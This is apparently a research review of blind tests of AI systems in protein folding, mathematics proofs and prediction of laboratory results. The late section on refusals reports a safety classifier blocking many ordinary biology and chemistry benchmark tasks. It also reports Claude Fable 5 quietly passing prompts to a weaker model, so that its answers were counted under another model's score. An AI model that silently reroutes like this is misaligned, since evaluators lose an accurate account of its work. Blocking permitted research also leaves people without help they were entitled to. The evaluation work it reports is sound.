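Anthropic's design work relied on such tools much more. Shanehsazzadeh (2026) reports in *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* that 354 of 1,320 designs bound their targets. The Claude models installed and ran specialist programs to generate the designs and predict their structures. This is good evidence that a language model can operate such programs, but it doesn't show that the model can predict a structure without them.

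### How a blind target stops being blind

When CASP posted a target's sequence in 1994, at most one laboratory had the structure. Laboratories later deposited the structures in the Protein Data Bank and described them in papers, and other laboratories determined the structures of related proteins. CASP also published the predictions. For the 2024 round, the website of the Protein Structure Prediction Center, which runs the contest's data centre, lists the difficulty of each scoring unit. A language model trained in 2026 may have learned from any of this material. Even without storing the coordinates of every atom, it could narrow down a structure from a sentence in a paper, since describing a protein as a bundle of four helices rules out most other folds.

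A benchmark can recreate the sequences, deadlines and tools of an early CASP round, but it cannot limit a model to what the participants knew at the time, even by cutting off its internet access.

The model has also had the chance to read three decades of papers on structure prediction. Suppose it has never seen a particular 1994 target but writes a program that infers contacts from related sequences, using statistics worked out only later. Writing that program takes real skill and would give the model an advantage over the methods of 1994, but much of the credit would belong to the researchers who developed the statistics.

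Those methods are also a weak baseline. The best median GDT_TS in 1994 was about half of AlphaFold 2's, so a language model could beat the early methods and still do far worse than current specialist programs.

It would be fairer to run old methods on new targets, as Baker's laboratory did in CASP14. For example, someone could run a 1990s threading program and a language model on the same unpublished structures from 2026.

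### Coding agents on the targets of CASP16

In *Dream-Folding-Bench*, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with more recent targets, from CASP16. They gave the targets to 12 coding agents (language models that write and run their own programs) from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The agents had a fixed time to predict the position of every atom and could not use other neural networks, such as AlphaFold. They had access to databases of sequences and structures in the "open-book" setting but not in the "closed-book" setting.

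Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 did best, averaging a GDT_TS of 56.9 with the databases and 24.1 without them. So without the databases, even the best agent was on average no better than a random model.

The low closed-book score is evidence against both recall and reasoning. The contest took place in 2024, so many of the structures were probably public before developers finished training the 2026 models. If Fable 5.2 had memorized those structures and could write them out, its score should have been much higher. It should also have been higher if the model could work out a fold from general knowledge of physics and chemistry. But a low average can include a few good predictions, and the agents might have done better with more time. The result is also weak evidence about how models would do on the early CASP targets, because researchers have had 30 years to write about those.

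The best agent scored 56.9 with the databases, which suggests that it often got the overall fold right. But this depended heavily on templates. The agents came close to AlphaFold 3 on targets with a close structural relative in the database, and scored less than half as much as AlphaFold 3 when a search found no template. Predictors in 1994 also struggled without templates, but the specialist groups in CASP16 had largely overcome this problem.

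An open-book test on old targets also depends on which structures are in the database. If the database had included everything deposited up to 2026, the agents could have looked up many of the answers. For some targets, a search found no template, which suggests that at least those targets' own structures were absent.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that people have "totally underestimated" coding agents at protein folding. The open-book results give this some support, since it is impressive for an agent to write its own modelling software within a time limit and nearly match AlphaFold 3 on even one class of target. The closed-book results do not seem to support the conclusion.

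The agents also lacked a good way to tell which of their attempts was better. Zheng and colleagues tested whether two physics-based tools could pick the more accurate of two attempts by the same agent in one session. The tools were Rosetta, a long-established modelling program, and a traditional force field, which estimates the energy of an arrangement of atoms. Neither did much better than chance, so the agents could not rely on them to improve a prediction step by step, though the agents' own judgement may have been better. Specialist programs have an advantage here because they are trained to estimate their own errors. The *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* found AlphaFold 3 better than AlphaFold 2 at estimating its errors and at selecting models.

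### Ouyang's test of Claude Mythos 5.1

Scores alone can't show how a model reached an answer. A few months before the excitement over protein folding, Ouyang tested Claude Mythos 5.1, another Anthropic model, to see whether it could fold a protein as a human expert would. He monitored its reasoning for signs of memorization and concluded that the models rely on recall.

Monitoring of this kind is better at detecting recall than at ruling it out. If a model identifies the protein, remembers its fold and then builds a structure to match, the written reasoning can reveal this. But a model may also recognize a protein without saying so, and its account of how it found the answer may be wrong. The same problem affects OpenAI's claim, quoted in らぼまる's *OpenAI、GPT-6が専用モデルなしでタンパク質構造と配列を設計できると発表* (2026), that its models' reasoning and code "suggest they draw on math, physics, chemistry, and biological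 knowledge". A plausible physical argument might have produced the design, or the model might have written it to justify a shape it already knew.

Ouyang's conclusion about Mythos 5.1 may not hold for later models, because Anthropic's models' knowledge of protein sequences changed quickly during 2026.

### Predicting the next amino acid

Xinming Tu (2026) measured this change in *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*. Well-known proteins were unsuitable because models could have learned their sequences from papers. Most leading models can recite the sequence of green fluorescent protein, for example, which many papers print. Tu chose 668 proteins from bacteria and similar microbes. They belong to 167 families with no known function, no solved structure and at most three papers each. None of the proteins has a close relative in UniProt, the main public database of protein sequences.

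Tu cut each protein at five points, gave the model the part before each cut and asked for the next ten amino acids. He scored only the first of the ten. He then repeated the test with each protein's amino acids shuffled. A model that relies only on how common each amino acid is should do equally well on both versions, so the difference in accuracy measures how much the order improves a model's predictions. Fable 5.2 was right 54% of the time on the real proteins and 9% on the shuffled ones. Guessing uniformly at random among the 20 amino acids would be right 5% of the time.

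The table compares some of the 22 general-purpose models with specialist protein language models, which learn only from sequences.

| Model | Type | Real minus shuffled accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | General-purpose | 45.1 |
| ProGen3-3B | Protein specialist | 32.5 |
| ProtGPT3-10B | Protein specialist | 27.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | General-purpose | 27.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | General-purpose | 14.9 |
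| Claude Opus 4.7 | General-purpose | 8.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | General-purpose | 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | General-purpose | 0.9 |

The highest score among the 14 models from other developers was GPT-6 Astra's 2.9. The ability appeared in Claude Opus 4.7 and grew sharply in Opus 5.5 and again in Fable 5.2. The latest Claude models also did better on larger protein families, as protein language models do, and they could predict proteins from families with no papers about them. Tu infers that Anthropic trained them on large numbers of protein sequences. That seems the most likely explanation, since a model could hardly learn the sequences of those families by reading about proteins.

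But a model trained on many sequences has not necessarily memorized a given one. With Leo Tianlai Chen, Tu repeated the test on 56 proteins that first became public in August 2026, after the models' training cutoff. No earlier known protein shared 50% or more of its sequence with any of them. The latest Claude models could still predict them. The sample is small, but if no newer data entered the training, the models could not have memorized these sequences and must have learned patterns that carry over to new proteins. They may have drawn on more distantly related proteins, as a biologist would.

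Tu tested models on sequences, not structures, but the two are connected. ESMFold predicts structures using what a protein language model has learned from sequences, so a general-purpose model might also acquire some knowledge of structure from sequences alone. So far, there is little sign that Fable 5.2 can use such knowledge. It did better on Tu's test than every open protein language model he ran, yet its closed-book structures in *Dream-Folding-Bench* were no better than random. Perhaps it has learned which amino acids tend to follow each other but cannot turn that into coordinates, or needs more time or better tools to do so.

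GPT-6, by contrast, showed no sign of training on large numbers of sequences, but it can design proteins that bind their targets. Its information about proteins probably comes from papers, code and general science. Ouyang's contrast between recall and reasoning is therefore too simple. A model may have stored the structure or read a description of it, and only these two routes depend on the answer having been public. It may also have learned patterns from related proteins, copied a template from a database or worked out the fold.

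### A test on unpublished structures

CASP17 would have been a natural place to test this, because its structures were not public during the prediction season. It is unclear whether anyone entered a general-purpose language model. Mao and Yang do not mention one in their report on the results.

A decisive experiment would give one language model, with no databases, both old CASP targets and structures that laboratories have solved but not released. Old and new targets may differ in difficulty, so the experiment also needs a baseline, such as a program that copies the closest relative in today's archive after the testers remove the targets' own structures. If L is the language model's mean GDT_TS and B is the baseline's, then

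gain from recall = (L_old − B_old) − (L_new − B_new)

Suppose the language model scores 60 on the old targets and 30 on the new ones, while the baseline scores 50 and 45. The gain is (60 − 50) − (30 − 45) = 25 points. Since a score of 30 on the new targets would also be barely better than random, recall would explain most of the model's success. If the gain were close to zero and the model also did well on the new targets, recall could not explain its success.

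Testers would not need many proteins to detect a large effect. If the difference between model and baseline varies across targets with a standard deviation of 25 points, they would need about 11 targets in each set for an 80% chance of detecting a 30-point gain at the usual 5% significance level. For a 10-point gain, they would need about 100 in each set, more than a CASP round usually offers.

If the model passed, the testers could compare its accuracy on new proteins from large families, from small families and with no known relatives. A model that relies on patterns in related sequences should do worse on smaller families, as the Claude models did in Tu's test, while one that works out the fold from physics and chemistry should do about equally well on all three groups.

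## First Proof: mathematics problems with withheld answers

Mathematicians often prove small results months before they publish them, which gives them a supply of questions with unpublished answers. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians used such results to test AI systems in a project called First Proof. Ten of them, including the Fields Medal winner Martin Hairer, each contributed one question from their own research. Most of the questions were lemmas, minor results proved on the way to a larger theorem. Each contributor had answered their question with a proof of about five pages or less, and had never posted the answer online or presented it in a talk.

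*First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) released its questions on 5 February, put encrypted answers online, and made them readable on 13 February. The encryption hid the answers from entrants and kept the organizers from changing them after seeing the entries. No AI company funded the first round or employed any of its authors. One of them, Daniel Spielman, told Scientific American that most papers about people using language models come from the companies that make them, which "comes across as a bit of an advertisement".

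Anyone could enter with any system, and the systems could search the web. The project's website said that an AI should not rely on people "for any mathematical idea or content". But the organizers asked only that entrants "ideally" share a complete transcript of their work with the AI, so nobody had to disclose how much a person had helped.

### Claims and corrections in the first round

The organizers tried the questions on two public models, Gemini 3.0 Deep Think and ChatGPT 5.2 Pro. Howlett (2026) reports in *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* that the models solved only problems 9 and 10. Both closely resemble published results. Problem 9 extends a theorem that its author had published in 2024. The model's answer to problem 10 was more efficient than that of the problem's author, Tamara Kolda, but she then found the main idea in an older paper that the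 model had not cited. Hairer had once posted a short sketch of a proof for problem 1 on his homepage, and ChatGPT wrongly cited it as a detailed proof.

At midnight on 13 February, a minute after the deadline, OpenAI posted ten attempts by a model that it was still training. Its chief scientist said that six had a high chance of being correct. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company withdrew its claim to have solved problem 2 after reading the official commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. It said that at least five of the attempts (problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10) were likely to be correct.

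OpenAI also said that its staff sometimes suggested the model retry strategies that had looked fruitful, asked it to expand parts of proofs after experts had commented, and chose the best of several attempts for some problems. The company conceded that the process was "not as clean as we would like". The blog that carried Kolda's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* called such human input "strictly against the rules". OpenAI said the supervision was limited, and it later added sample prompts to simulate its staff's interactions with the model. The samples are less useful than transcripts because they don't show whether a suggestion contained the key idea. The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research* reports that OpenAI now believes it can solve such problems with a simple prompting strategy, but the ten answers were already public.

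Choosing among attempts can matter as much as giving hints. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, and an expert can recognize a correct proof, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

A model that succeeds 20% of the time would appear to succeed 67% of the time with five attempts.

Google DeepMind allowed less human involvement with its mathematics agent, Aletheia. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, pasted in the questions unchanged and did not interact with the agent afterwards, even to ask what a step meant. They ran two versions, which both offered solutions to the same six problems and none to the other four. Experts accepted four solutions from one version and five from the other. Aletheia solved all six if the better solution to each problem is counted, but choosing the better one again required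 human expertise, and some of the experts had ties to Google.

On problem 8, only five of the seven experts accepted the proof. They largely agreed about the mathematics but disagreed about whether its sketchy steps needed more than "minor revisions". The team couldn't get internal permission to publish its solutions in time, so it e-mailed them to the organizers 52 minutes before the deadline, and Abouzaid later confirmed this.

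Together, the two companies had plausible solutions to eight problems, while people using public models had solved three, including the two from the organizers' own tests. Howlett (2026), in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, suggests that the companies may have had better models, better software around them, or undisclosed help from mathematicians. The first round's results don't show which of these explains the difference because, according to Nature, nobody could independently check that the systems had worked alone.

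### Later rounds under the organizers' control

For the second round, in June 2026, the organizers ran every system themselves. They turned down offers to test companies' internal models, according to the news site of Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) accepted only systems that used publicly available models and whose code and logs could be published. Each system started on a fresh rented computer and had 24 hours to work on all ten problems without human input. These rules largely removed doubts about human help, but the results no longer covered companies' strongest models.

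| | February 2026 | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum length of human proof | About 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Who ran the systems | Entrants | Organizers | Organizers |
| Systems | Open to anyone | Four | Five |
| Grading | Informal online discussion | 30 expert referees | 30 expert referees |
| Penalty for wrong answers | None | None | Negative points |
| Best single entrant | 6 of 10, one disputed | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

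Referees saw the solutions under random animal names and gave each one of four ratings: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions, or rejected. The first two counted as a pass. To avoid disputes like the one over problem 8, the organizers defined a minor error as one that a referee would trust a specialist to fix without checking the correction.

Seven of the ten problems received a passing answer from at least one system. The best system was ProofCouncil, built by a mostly academic team. It calls several models and has them check each other's work. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* credited the best system with six or seven problems, and First Proof's later figures imply seven.

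The contributors had stated in advance what was new in their proofs and how hard the proofs had been to find, so nobody could decide afterwards that a solved problem had been easy. The time they had spent was a poor predictor of whether a system could solve a problem. Larry Guth had needed about two weeks of part-time work for his geometry problem, and no system made substantial progress on it. Three mathematicians had spent four to five weeks on a problem about random processes, and one system solved it by a new route that impressed the referees.

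Problem 2 shows how much a related result can help. In 2025, Richard Schwartz had published a proof that a paper strip must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide to form a smooth Möbius band, a loop with a half twist. For First Proof, he asked for the same bound for surfaces made of stretched and squeezed triangles, so that a system could not simply cite his theorem. He expected a good graduate student who knew his proof could solve the problem fairly quickly, but someone who did not might need years. Three systems solved it, all by adapting his proof, and two reused even his labels without citing him. Their success is therefore weak evidence of whether they could have found the original idea.

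For some problems, the withheld proof was not a complete answer key. Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov asked for which probabilities p the inequality

Pr[w₁v₁ + … + wₘvₘ ≥ p] ≥ p

always holds, if the weights w are non-negative and add up to 1, and each v is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The weighted sum has an average of p, so the question is when it reaches its average with probability at least p. Their own proof covers only p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. ProofCouncil found counterexamples for every p between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2, and proved the inequality for p = 1/k for every positive whole number k, and for p = 2/k when k is at least 6. It missed the link to a well-known conjecture on which the human proof depends. The referees still passed it and judged part of it new, which a grader who looked only for a match with the human proof would have missed.

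The organizers had contributors try candidate problems on several public models before choosing the final ten, none of which the models solved. Choosing problems this way makes them more informative but probably harder than a typical lemma of the same length. CASP17's preference for proteins that AlphaFold 3 gets wrong has a similar effect.

The third round added negative points because wrong proofs take up referees' time. For example, if a correct proof earned one point and a wrong one lost one, answering would raise a system's expected score only if its proof was more likely right than wrong. CASP's stricter scoring rule instead encourages entrants to submit doubtful predictions, since it penalizes a missing prediction as heavily as a very bad one.

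First Proof (2026) reports that in the third round, ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems for $1,888 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven for $36. Each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system. Both ProofCouncil and OpenAI's entry solved two more problems than in June, but the problems are new each time, and a difference of two out of ten could be due to chance or easier questions. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists one entrant built on an open-weight model, Kimi K3, which anyone can download and run. Every answer it submitted had major errors, although the run cost about $2,000.

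The systems still did not reliably credit earlier work. The referees found adequate citations in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. First Proof now also accepts unrestricted donations from OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which had systems in the third round. As in CASP, anonymous grading and published records limit what a donor could gain.

### Problems that nobody has solved

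A tester doesn't need a withheld answer if a computer can check the proof. In Lean, a language for writing formal proofs, a program verifies that each step follows from the ones before, so referees don't have to search hundreds of pages for a mistake. People only have to check that the formal statement matches the original problem.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI counted 63% of these problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases, and that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three papers and repaired 14 others. One of the most important results concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The model proved that no zero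 has a real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had previously excluded zeros only from a thin, narrowing area at the edge of the region where they could lie. The formal statement is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the function, which leaves little room for it to differ from the intended claim.

OpenAI also disclosed that it had tried about 4,000 problems, so the model made some progress on about 9% of them and fully solved about 6%. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* had presented "a selection of ten results" on problems that had seen no progress for at least a decade. Willison (2026) noted that the company had spent less than $2,000 on each but had not said how many other problems it had spent as much on without success. A mathematician deciding whether to use such a system needs to know whether the ten solutions came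 from closer to 20 attempts or 2,000.

The number of problems tried also affects the cost. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each October result took $100 to $1,000 of computing. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the total cost per problem with a result was about eleven times that, or roughly $1,100 to $11,000. The zeta result did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure and probably cost far more.

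Unless proofs are checked by computer, the number of problems tried affects how much to trust an announced proof. Suppose a system solves 5% of the problems on a list and produces a convincing but false proof for another 2%. Out of 4,000 problems, it would produce 200 real solutions and 80 false ones, so 29% of its announced solutions would be wrong. On an easier list, where it solved half the problems and still produced false proofs for 2%, only 4% would be wrong. This difficulty doesn't arise for results checked in Lean.

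*Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) says that a claim about AI capability has to specify the success rate, the expense, the human supervision and the fields of mathematics. The October release gives little information about supervision, since OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results. It also does not explain how the company chose its 4,000 problems, and a different list could give a very different success rate.

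Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator", because they don't show how many problems were attempted. They therefore chose a fixed set of problems in advance, taking 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős from a list of 652 for their interest and difficulty. Five AI systems had $300 for each problem and had to prove or disprove it in Lean without human help. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the others solved none.

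GPT-6 Astra scored 70% in the third round of First Proof, largely because First Proof poses a different kind of problem from a test made of open problems. Every First Proof question has a human proof of limited length, so a failure shows that the system missed something within reach. A failure on an open problem is less informative, because the problem may be far too hard for anyone. But knowing that a short proof exists is a hint that mathematicians working on open problems don't get. The organizers told the models in their February prompts that each question had an answer.

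### Unpublished ideas in a developer's tool

Even when nobody has a full solution, someone may have the idea that leads to one. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. It shows that a smooth outside force can lead to infinite speeds in the equations. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) describes a dispute over credit for the proof. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies it saw that work. Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool in the preceding two months, and the company says his prompts could not have influenced its model.

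The computer check cannot settle this, because it shows that a proof is valid but not where its ideas came from. Outsiders would need to know what OpenAI kept from Buckmaster's sessions, whether any of it was used in training, and what OpenAI's researchers had heard from other people. Contest rules usually keep entrants away from the answers, but they seldom restrict what people who know the answers type into an entrant's products.

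In February, First Proof's organizers turned off the setting that lets companies train on their chats, though Google still kept the chats for three days and OpenAI for 30 days. For the second round, they asked contributors not to discuss their problems with any AI system unless its provider stored nothing. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro was not available on those terms, so they left it out of the preliminary tests. The rule can't cover other mathematicians working on the same question, and it would be much harder to apply to a famous open problem that hundreds of people discuss with chatbots.

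### The part of research that First Proof tests

A blind test works well for proofs because a correct proof counts regardless of how the system found it, whereas judges of open-ended research may disagree about how to define success. The test also needs no new measurements. But experts have to read any proof not written in Lean, and the length limits exclude long arguments.

Abouzaid and his colleagues also stress that they test only the last and best-defined stage of research, after someone has chosen the question and the concepts. They give the example of Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional spaces. Before Perelman could prove it, William Thurston had to find a new way of thinking about such spaces, and Richard Hamilton had to invent a process that gradually changes their shape. First Proof would have tested only Perelman's step.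 The organizers wrote in June that they had no concrete proposal for testing whether an AI can come up with interesting conjectures or useful definitions. A withheld answer would help little there, since two mathematicians could reasonably choose different questions.

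## Predicting laboratory experiments that have not been published

An unpublished measurement can serve in a blind test much as an unpublished proof does. In November 2026, a team led by UniPat AI released a test of this kind for research agents, which Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Science Prediction Universe*. (The first author is Zengji Tu, not the Xinming Tu who tested models on protein sequences.)

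### Earlier tests without tools

In BrainBench, a 2024 benchmark, a model sees two versions of a neuroscience abstract, one real and one altered, and must pick the real one. Its developers reported that language models did better than human experts. But choosing between two abstracts is easier than predicting a result, because the rest of the text can contain clues and a random guess is right half the time.

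*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues) contains 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, drawn from papers that appeared after March 2025. Some are multiple-choice, and others ask for a number or a description of the result. The models answered between 14% and 26% correctly, and human experts about 20%. But the experts knew much better which of their answers to trust. They were right on about 80% of the questions they judged predictable without running the experiment, and on about 5% of those they judged unpredictable. The models were right about 20% of the time even when they expressed high confidence. A laboratory that wants to skip experiments with predictable outcomes would therefore have learned more from the experts.

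Both results are now mainly of historical interest. The models in *SciPredict*, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, are about a year old, and newer models may have trained on the papers behind the questions. The models could not search or run calculations in either test. In *SciPredict*, background notes written by experts raised accuracy by about 3% on average, while notes that the models wrote for themselves usually lowered it. An agent that could find the right background might have done better.

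### Ranking experiments by their outcome

Science Prediction Universe has 116 tasks in chemistry, materials science, biology and medicine. Tu and colleagues built 100 public tasks from 85 papers that Nature Portfolio journals published between January 2025 and August 2026. They built the other 16 tasks, which are private, from experiments that partner laboratories had run but not published.

Each task describes a set of experiments (the median is 16) that differ in, for example, an ingredient or a mutation. The agent has to rank them by a measured outcome, such as the yield of a reaction. It has eight hours, a computer with a graphics processor and access to the web, and it may install any software. In one public task, 13 versions of a copper-catalyzed reaction differed only in the base added to the mixture. GPT-6 Astra worked on this task for 6.6 hours, revised its ranking twice and scored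 0.75.

The score is Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how closely two orderings of the same items agree. If there are n items without ties, and dᵢ is the difference between the predicted and measured ranks of item i, then

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

A perfect ranking scores 1, a complete reversal scores −1, and random rankings average 0. Suppose an agent ranks five reactions correctly except for two neighbors, which it swaps. The differences in rank are 1 and −1 for those two and 0 for the rest, so the score is 1 − (6 × 2)/(5 × 24) = 0.9. If it swaps the first and last reactions instead, the squared differences add up to 32 and the score falls to −0.6. Large errors in rank therefore lower the score far more than small ones. The score ignores the size of the measured differences, so swapping neighboring reactions with yields of 50% and 51% lowers it as much as swapping neighboring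 reactions with yields of 10% and 90%.

High scores on small tasks can easily be due to luck. Five of the 120 orders of five items score at least 0.9, so a random ranking does this well about 4% of the time. For each task, Tu and colleagues generated 4,000 random rankings and set a chance threshold that only the top 5% of them exceed. The median threshold is 0.44, but the threshold is between 0.71 and 0.80 for public tasks with fewer than seven experiments.

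The measured values are kept in a separate environment that has no network access and that the agent never reaches. A program there compares the submitted ranking with the measurements, so an agent gains nothing by writing a persuasive report.

### Scores and the effect of more computation

Tu and colleagues tested 12 models in 13 configurations, with GPT-6 Astra run at two effort settings. None of the models was UniPat AI's own. Each configuration had one official run per task. The table shows seven of the 13 configurations. The public means include an adjustment for refused tasks, which the next part explains.

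| Configuration | Public tasks scored | Public mean | Private tasks scored | Private mean | Cost per public run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44 | 0.478 | 3 | 0.420 | $24.11 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium effort | 100 | 0.431 | 12 | 0.297 | $9.59 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99 | 0.424 | 14 | 0.405 | $37.44 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 30 | 0.421 | 2 | 0.214 | $36.42 |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 100 | 0.409 | 12 | 0.322 | $65.91 |
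| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100 | 0.254 | 16 | 0.324 | $0.22 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 98 | 0.227 | 15 | 0.392 | $4.26 |

The public means of all 13 configurations ranged from 0.227 to 0.478. The median run scored 0.40, and a typical run ordered about 64% of the pairs of experiments correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The configurations beat the chance threshold on 34% to 52% of the tasks they completed, far above the 5% expected from random rankings. Still, a chemist who relied on one of these agents would often be misled.

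Six configurations, all using Anthropic or OpenAI models, scored at least 0.393, and the other seven scored 0.315 or less. When Tu and colleagues simulated new runs on the same tasks, the leading six stayed ahead in 98.6% of simulations. When they also resampled the tasks, this fell to 69.2%, so the split depends substantially on which experiments were in the test.

More computation did not detectably improve scores. GPT-6 Astra typically worked 4.8 times as long on a task at maximum effort as at medium effort, and its average score was 0.022 lower. The 95% interval for the gain from maximum effort runs from −0.074 to 0.031, so a large benefit is unlikely for this model. At maximum effort, it wrote its first complete ranking about a quarter of the way into a run, and that draft was as accurate as the ranking it submitted. The evidence is weaker for the other models because the agents decided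 how long to work.

On some tasks, an agent's score depended much more on what it calculated than on how long it spent. One public task asked for a ranking of eight molecules by the share of absorbed light they re-emit. All 13 configurations ran quantum-chemistry calculations, for 4.7 to 8.0 hours. The five that ranked the molecules by the processes that drain energy from the light-emitting state scored between 0.55 and 0.88. The four that ranked them mainly by the strength of the light-emitting transition scored between −0.50 and 0.17. Tu and colleagues found such explanations after seeing the scores, when it is easier to identify the right quantity. Across all the public runs, no method was detectably associated with the score.

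### Agents that agree with one another

The agents' rankings agreed with one another much more than with the measurements (0.52 against 0.33). One reason is that the agents tended to assume steady trends. When the experiments in a group differed in a quantity such as temperature or concentration, a quarter of the submitted rankings followed that quantity almost exactly, compared with 11% of the measured rankings. One task was to predict the response of a strain sensor at four temperatures. Ten of the 13 configurations submitted a steady rise or fall with temperature and scored 0.222 or −0.222. Claude Opus 5.5, which spent 7.4 hours modeling the contacts between grains in the sensor's film, scored 0.978.

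The test probably makes this habit look worse than it is. The experts who built the public tasks avoided comparisons in which the outcome simply rose or fell with one condition, because an agent could score well by extending the trend. The assumption would be right more often in ordinary laboratory work.

Measurement noise also lowers the agents' agreement with the experimental results, but not their agreement with one another. If two repeats of an experiment correlate at 0.64, even a perfect prediction of the true values would correlate with either repeat at only about √0.64, or 0.8. The best possible score is therefore below 1, and how far below depends on how well each experiment would repeat.

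Even so, a scientist should not take agreement among several agents as strong evidence that they are right. Consensus was also a poor guide in CASP's COVID-19 exercise. The agents' predictions of their own scores were not much more reliable. In the 63 reports where an agent gave an expected score, it was on average 0.20 too high, and its correlation with the actual score was only 0.13. The models in *SciPredict* had the same problem, and access to tools does not seem to have fixed it.

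*SciPredict* compared models with human experts, but the main results of Science Prediction Universe compare agents only with chance and with one another. They therefore don't show whether a chemist given the same eight hours would score above or below 0.478.

### Missing scores caused by refusals

Claude Opus 5.5 refused 56 of the 100 public tasks, and Claude Fable 5.1 refused 69. All 125 refusals came from Anthropic's safety classifier for biological risk, a program that blocks requests it flags as dangerous. Both models refused every medicine task and most of the biology and chemistry tasks. As a result, only 28 of the 116 tasks had scores from all 13 configurations, and 20 of these were in materials science. For the other 11 configurations, 94 tasks had scores from all of them.

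Which model comes first depends on how refusals are scored. The grading program gives −1 to a run without a valid ranking, which put Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 last, with averages of −0.329 and −0.537. If refusals are excluded, Opus 5.5 comes first. The penalty makes sense for a biologist choosing an assistant, who gets nothing from a model that refuses, but a refusal should not count as a wrong prediction when the aim is to measure what the model can do. CASP penalizes missing entries because groups might otherwise enter only favorable targets. That reason has less force here, because the safety classifier stopped the runs regardless of the model's chances of success.

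Leaving refusals out creates another problem, because a model might have refused the hardest tasks. Tu and colleagues therefore fitted a model in which each score is the sum of a task effect and a configuration effect:

score = μ(task) + α(configuration)

Suppose configuration A scores 0.6 on an easy task and 0.2 on a hard one, and configuration B scores 0.7 on the easy task and refuses the hard one. Their raw means are 0.4 and 0.7. But B scored only 0.1 higher on the task they both attempted, so its adjusted mean is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5.

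This assumes that B would also have been 0.1 better on the hard task. The results give some reason to doubt that, since about 49% of the variation in scores came from particular configurations doing unusually well or badly on particular tasks. But the discipline of a task explained little of this variation, and the other 11 configurations did not do detectably worse on the refused tasks. The leading six configurations were also the top six on the 28 shared tasks. Opus 5.5 probably belongs in the leading group, but its exact mean is uncertain, and the test gives no direct evidence about its ability in medicine.

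Other testers had similar trouble with an earlier model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organizations could not fully evaluate Claude Fable 5 because it refused some prompts or passed them to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. Rerouting is worse for a test than an open refusal if the tester doesn't notice it, because Opus's answers then count towards Fable's score. Vetted access could help. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, and Fable has strong biology safeguards. Organizations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply to use Mythos. A tester with that access could measure the model's ability and separately report how often the public version refuses.

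### Safeguards and selection in the public tasks

The answers to the public tasks are online, and an agent with web access could look for them. Tu and colleagues withheld the name of each source study, gave the experiments neutral labels and shuffled their order. The rules forbade agents from using the source study or the results of similar experiments, even from memory, and required them to stop if they came across such results. The search tools recorded requests but did not block any, so the public tasks stay blind only if the agents obey the rules, although the testers can look for violations afterwards.

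A scan of the 1,300 public runs found 110 in which a tool returned something that identified the source study. These runs scored 0.053 higher than comparable ones (95% interval 0.001 to 0.112), although a second statistical test did not find the difference significant. This effect is too small to explain the statistically clear gaps between the leading and trailing configurations, which ranged from 0.14 to 0.29. However, the scan could miss a web page that gave a result without naming the study, and it could not detect when an agent remembered a result. In 42% of the reports, agents disclosed remembering some results. Their scores were not detectably higher, but this comparison depends on agents noticing and reporting what they remember.

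The scores also depend on how Tu and colleagues chose the public tasks. After pilot runs on a larger set of candidates, they picked one task in each of 29 subfields and 71 more, partly for "informative difficulty", which they judged mainly from GPT-6 Astra's pilot scores. A test needs tasks of suitable difficulty, but because of this selection, Opus 5.5's mean of 0.478 does not estimate how well it would rank laboratory experiments in general.

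Selecting tasks by one model's scores can also bias comparisons with that model. Dropping tasks on which Astra had scored well would put it at a disadvantage against models with other strengths, much as CASP17's choice of proteins does to AlphaFold 3. Removing those it had failed completely would instead favor it. It is unclear from the description of the procedure which effect was larger.

### What the private tasks add

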